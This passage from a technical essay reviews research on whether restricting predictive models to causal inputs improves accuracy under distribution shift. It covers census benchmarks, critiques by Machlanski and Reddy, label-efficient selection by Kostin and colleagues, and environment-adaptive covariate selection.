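The income task, predicting whether an employed adult earns at least $56,000, was more demanding. Its target is New England. Reddy and colleagues later reran it and report that a neural network was right for 82.9% of people in the source and 81.5% in New England. Invariant risk minimisation scored 67.9% and 60.2%. Nastl and Hardt report the same 7.7-point drop for always guessing the more common label, so the method had apparently learned nothing beyond that.

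Using only causal inputs did not reduce the drop in accuracy between source and target either. In seven tasks, the drop was significantly smaller with all inputs than with only causal ones. The reverse was true only for predicting deaths in hospital, where the causal model predicted that everyone would survive.

These drops provide little evidence about whether P(Y | causes) had changed. In seven of the 16 tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the more common label. Such a model loses accuracy whenever that label becomes less common, whether or not P(Y | causes) changes.

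More surprisingly, adding anticausal inputs to the causal ones improved target accuracy in all five tasks that had them. Predictors that used only the anticausal inputs were no better than a constant guess in the source, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly in the target.

As checks, Nastl and Hardt moved single inputs in or out of the causal groups and tried 500 random subsets of the inputs for each of 14 tasks. Hardly any subset beat the full set, except in one task, predicting whether a student answers a question correctly. There, models did better without the input that records which skill the question tests. This input is almost certainly a cause of the label, so the exception doesn't favour causal models.

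Automated methods did not help. Invariant risk minimisation and four similar methods never outperformed ordinary models trained on the arguably causal inputs. Algorithms that search for causes in the data rarely found any, and one named the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although it is more plausibly an effect.

Nastl and Hardt suggest a simple explanation for why models that use all the features succeed. They argue that if the domains are positive reweightings of one another, the most accurate classifier in one is also the most accurate in the others. This is true when the weights depend only on the inputs, as in covariate shift with overlap, but it can fail when the weights depend on the label, as in the earlier diagnostic test example, where the best guess after a positive result changed from healthy to ill.

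### Whether the chosen inputs met the conditions

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply that these tasks do not meet the theory's conditions. They examined the three tasks in which causal models fell furthest behind: income, public health insurance and voting. Nastl and Hardt's appendix plots how much each input's relation to the label changes between domains. Many of the largest changes were in inputs classed as causal or arguably causal, such as race and place of birth in the income task. The relation hardly changed for many non-causal inputs.

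Machlanski and colleagues conclude that Nastl and Hardt had misclassified some inputs or that hidden common causes were present. They think the models with all inputs did better because those models could use stable non-causal inputs.

The list of inputs for the income task supports this reply. Only age, sex, race and place of birth count as causal. Education, occupation and hours worked are listed as "arguably causal", because income may also affect them. The causal model therefore omits several obvious direct causes of income, and its inputs affect income partly through those causes. Age had the same weakness as a predictor of stroke in an earlier example.

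The arguably causal set does include education, occupation and hours, and it still did no better than using all the features. But it may also contain effects of income, so it doesn't meet the conditions either.

The plots themselves are weaker evidence because they take one input at a time, whereas the theory requires the label's distribution given all its causes to stay fixed. Even if that distribution does stay fixed, one cause's relation to the label can change because another cause has shifted.

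The plotted distances also seem to depend on the inputs' units. They reach about 3 in the childhood lead poisoning task and about 200 million in the poverty task, where many inputs are sums of money.

Lack of overlap is a further problem in the insurance task, where the source contains only people without a disability. Machlanski and colleagues cite difficulties with vision and cognition as causal inputs that shifted, but the survey counts anyone with either difficulty as disabled. Nobody in the source therefore has either difficulty, so people who do cannot be compared across the source and target.

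### How strong the shift must be

Machlanski and colleagues also simulated data to show when a causal model wins. In their equation,

y = ax + s·br + noise

x is the causal input, r stands for the non-causal ones, and s is 1 in the source. When s was also 1 in the target, the model with all inputs predicted better. When s was −1, so that the relation with r had reversed, the model with x alone did.

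The point at which the advantage changes hands is easy to calculate. If r is a single input with variance 1, uncorrelated with x, and the noise also has variance 1, the target errors are

- 1 + (1 − s)²b² for the model with both inputs
- 1 + s²b² for the model with x alone

The causal model wins only if s is below ½, which means that the relation with r must have lost more than half its strength or reversed. (Read literally, the equation makes r a cause of y, so changing s would alter Y's own mechanism, which the guarantee excludes. But the same arithmetic applies to any input whose relation to the label weakens.)

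Nastl and Hardt found the same in simulations, where they generated causes, effects and other correlated variables, then shifted one kind of variable at a time by increasing amounts. Using all the inputs gave the best target accuracy except when the shift was strong and affected only the anticausal inputs, in which case the causal model did better. Zuo and Wang cite similar work by Salaudeen and colleagues, who argue that many benchmarks favour ordinary training because their shifts leave non-causal correlations intact.

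### Blaming hidden common causes

Reddy and colleagues attribute this to shifts in hidden common causes, such as night work in the coffee example. A non-causal input may then help because it carries information about those hidden causes.

They demonstrated this with simulated data in which U is a hidden common cause:

X = 0.3U + noise and Y = X − 2U + noise

The domains differed in the average value of U. Reddy and colleagues added up to 20 inputs that neither affect Y nor result from it, each equal to 0.1U plus noise. The more of these inputs the model had, the smaller its error in new domains, because U can be estimated closely from enough of them and P(Y | X, U) is the same in every domain. But the simulation also keeps the relation between U and the added inputs fixed, and in real data that relation may change.

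Reddy and colleagues looked for hidden common causes in real data by measuring four kinds of shift in eight of Nastl and Hardt's tasks. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The Y|X shift, for example, is the information the domain gives about the label once the inputs are known. All four shifts were above zero in every task, and Reddy and colleagues take this as a sign of hidden common causes.

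The measurements are not reliable enough to support this. In seven of the eight tasks, the estimated Y|X shift is between 1.88 and 2.13 bits, but nothing can give more than one bit of information about a yes-or-no label. The reported label shift for income, 0.075 bits, also looks far too large. High earners make up about 32% of the source and 40% of New England, which implies a shift of at most 0.005 bits.

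Even accurate measurements would not identify the cause of the shifts, because a rise in a disease's prevalence together with a new scanner could produce all four with no hidden common cause. Reddy and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, a language model, to suggest hidden common causes for each dataset. Its suggestions, such as state welfare policies, are plausible hypotheses that need testing.

Their comparison of input sets is more informative. The table shows average target accuracy for five methods. Group DRO minimises error on the group where error is highest, and V-REx penalises differences in error between training domains.

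| Method | Causal inputs | Arguably causal inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| V-REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

For every method except invariant risk minimisation, nearly all the improvement came from adding the arguably causal inputs. Adding the remaining inputs slightly reduced accuracy for three of the five methods. Reddy and colleagues averaged over randomly chosen settings here, whereas Nastl and Hardt tuned theirs, so the advantage of using all inputs may depend partly on tuning. The results also fit with the strictly causal sets having been too small, since many of the arguably causal inputs are probably causes.

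Reddy and colleagues conclude more broadly that models should learn relations specific to each domain instead of one relation that holds everywhere. In their simulation, giving a linear model the mean and spread of X in each domain let it recover the correct slope, because those statistics indicate roughly where U lies.

The supporting theorem has a flaw. For causal prediction, its proof assumes that conditioning on the label never weakens the dependence between inputs and domain, and that conditioning on the inputs never strengthens the dependence between label and domain. But information theory implies that these two changes in dependence are always equal, so both assumptions can hold only when both changes are zero. The theorem therefore covers only that case.

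### Using a few target labels

If causal inputs are best under some shifts and not others, a small labelled sample from the target might show which inputs to use. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, worked out when such a sample can do this for linear regression with plentiful source data.

They use skin cancer to illustrate the problem. A researcher knows two causes and two symptoms, and knows that one symptom appears differently in populations with different skin tones. The researcher doesn't know whether the other symptom has shifted. The two candidates are therefore a model that uses only the causes and one that also uses the second symptom. If that symptom has not shifted, the larger model is also safe and probably more accurate.

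Kostin and colleagues call the difference between a candidate's target error and the best candidate's error its margin. Their method can take full advantage of the best candidate if the other margins are larger than roughly

log(number of candidates) / number of target labels

The source sample must also be large enough to fit the candidates well, and the inputs must not shift so much that errors in the source no longer help predict errors in the target. Ordinary cross-validation may need margins proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels. With 100 labels and ignoring constants, that is a margin of 0.1 instead of 0.01.

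In favourable cases, causal knowledge greatly reduces the number of target labels needed. To come within ε of the best possible error with d inputs, a learner without causal knowledge needs a number of labels proportional to d/ε, while a method that uses it needs a number proportional to d. For 20 inputs and an ε of 0.01, d/ε is 2,000, which is 100 times d.

Kostin and colleagues also prove that if the margin is too small, no method can reliably perform nearly as well as the better of two candidates, even with unlimited source data. They show that large shifts produce large margins in linear causal models, which fits the view that causal knowledge is most useful when shifts are large.

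In the earlier example of an exposure and a symptom, including the symptom reduces the error from 1 to 0.5 if the symptom doesn't shift, but raises it to 2.75 if the symptom shifts by 3. Both differences are large enough to detect with a modest number of labels. With a shift of about 1.4, the models with and without the symptom can't be told apart using labels, but the choice hardly matters because they are equally accurate.

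### Choosing inputs for each environment

Zuo and Wang try to make the choice without target labels. In their earlier example, the non-causal input Q helps only while it tracks the unrecorded cause, B. If Q becomes noisy, its variance rises and its correlation with the recorded cause, A, weakens. Both changes are visible in unlabelled data.

Environment-adaptive covariate selection fits one predictor for each set of inputs, using the pooled training data. It uses many labelled training domains to learn how statistics of the inputs relate to each predictor's error. For a new domain, it calculates these statistics from unlabelled inputs and picks the set with the lowest expected error. In simulations, the method kept Q among the inputs where it helped and dropped it where it did harm.

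The training domains must include some in which the non-causal inputs became unreliable, or the method cannot learn to detect this. Zuo and Wang also prove that no statistic of the inputs is enough to choose the right set of inputs when two shifts look the same but a different set works better under each.

Their example can illustrate this. Suppose that the average of Q rises by 2 in the target. Either B has risen by 2, or something has raised Q alone, such as a change in how people measure it. The distribution of A and Q is identical in both cases, but the errors are not:

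| What rose by 2 | Error using A alone | Error using A and Q |
|---|---|---|
| The unrecorded cause, B | 6 | 2.5 |
| Q alone | 2 | 2.5 |

Zuo and Wang report that choosing inputs according to the environment worked better than using fixed sets of inputs, both in simulations and in two applications. The gains were small in the census income application.

### Which benchmark would settle it

Neither Nastl and Hardt nor their critics claim that the recorded causes in these tables guarantee a fixed conditional, and the frequent Y|X shifts in WhyShift's census data suggest that they don't. Nastl and Hardt accept the theory but consider its assumptions unrealistic for tables like these, and they point out that even genuine causal effects vary between places. For example, smaller classes seem to improve teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California. Machlanski and colleagues also conclude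 that the assumptions failed in these data, and Reddy and colleagues regard hidden common causes as unavoidable.

Researchers disagree about whether causal knowledge improves predictions in practice. Nastl and Hardt place the burden of proof on those who say it does. Some papers report gains from recent methods, but these gains do not come from restricting a model to causes.

*CAFE* (2026) uses an approximate causal graph as a loose guide for constructing new inputs. On census data, its models kept 91.4% to 95.2% of their original performance when moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. A rival method based on correlations did worse than using the unmodified inputs in two of these three shifts. The share of performance retained can be misleading, however, because a poor model may also retain most of its performance. For example, always guessing the lower income in Nastl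 and Hardt's task retains 89% of its accuracy in New England.

*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) comes closer to testing the rule. Its main model uses only variables that an algorithm identified as causes. Trained on patients aged 75 or under, the model predicted well for older patients, but a version that also used non-causal variables did better. This split is not a severe test, though. If age is among the inputs, selecting patients by age leaves P(Y|X) fixed, so there is no reason to expect the non-causal inputs to become misleading.

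Nastl and Hardt propose two medical tasks where causal methods might show an advantage. One is to predict which pneumonia patients would be safe at home, using records of patients treated in hospital. In those records, patients with asthma were less likely to die because hospitals sent them to intensive care, which they would not get at home.

This case calls for causal reasoning, but using only causes as inputs would not solve it. Asthma is a cause of the outcome, partly through the treatment it prompts, so a model restricted to causes would still include it and underestimate the danger. The researcher also needs to model the treatment.

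The other task is to predict deaths in a hospital before and after it changed its clinical information system in 2008. Models trained on the raw records from 2001 and 2002 became much less accurate after the change, while models using measurements grouped into clinical concepts stayed accurate. Nastl and Hardt say this could support causal modelling if the concepts reflect causal relationships. A simpler explanation is that the grouping combined different records of the same measurement, much as calibrating the monitors solved the problem with the sepsis model.

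A benchmark that met all the theory's conditions would favour causal models almost by design, if its shifts were strong enough. It would confirm the mathematics without showing how often those conditions occur. A more useful test would use tasks where people apply models trained on one population to another in practice. Researchers would draw the causal graph and choose their inputs before seeing any target labels. The test would also need labels from both populations, to check whether P(Y | causes) had stayed fixed, and some shifts large enough to make non-causal inputs unreliable.
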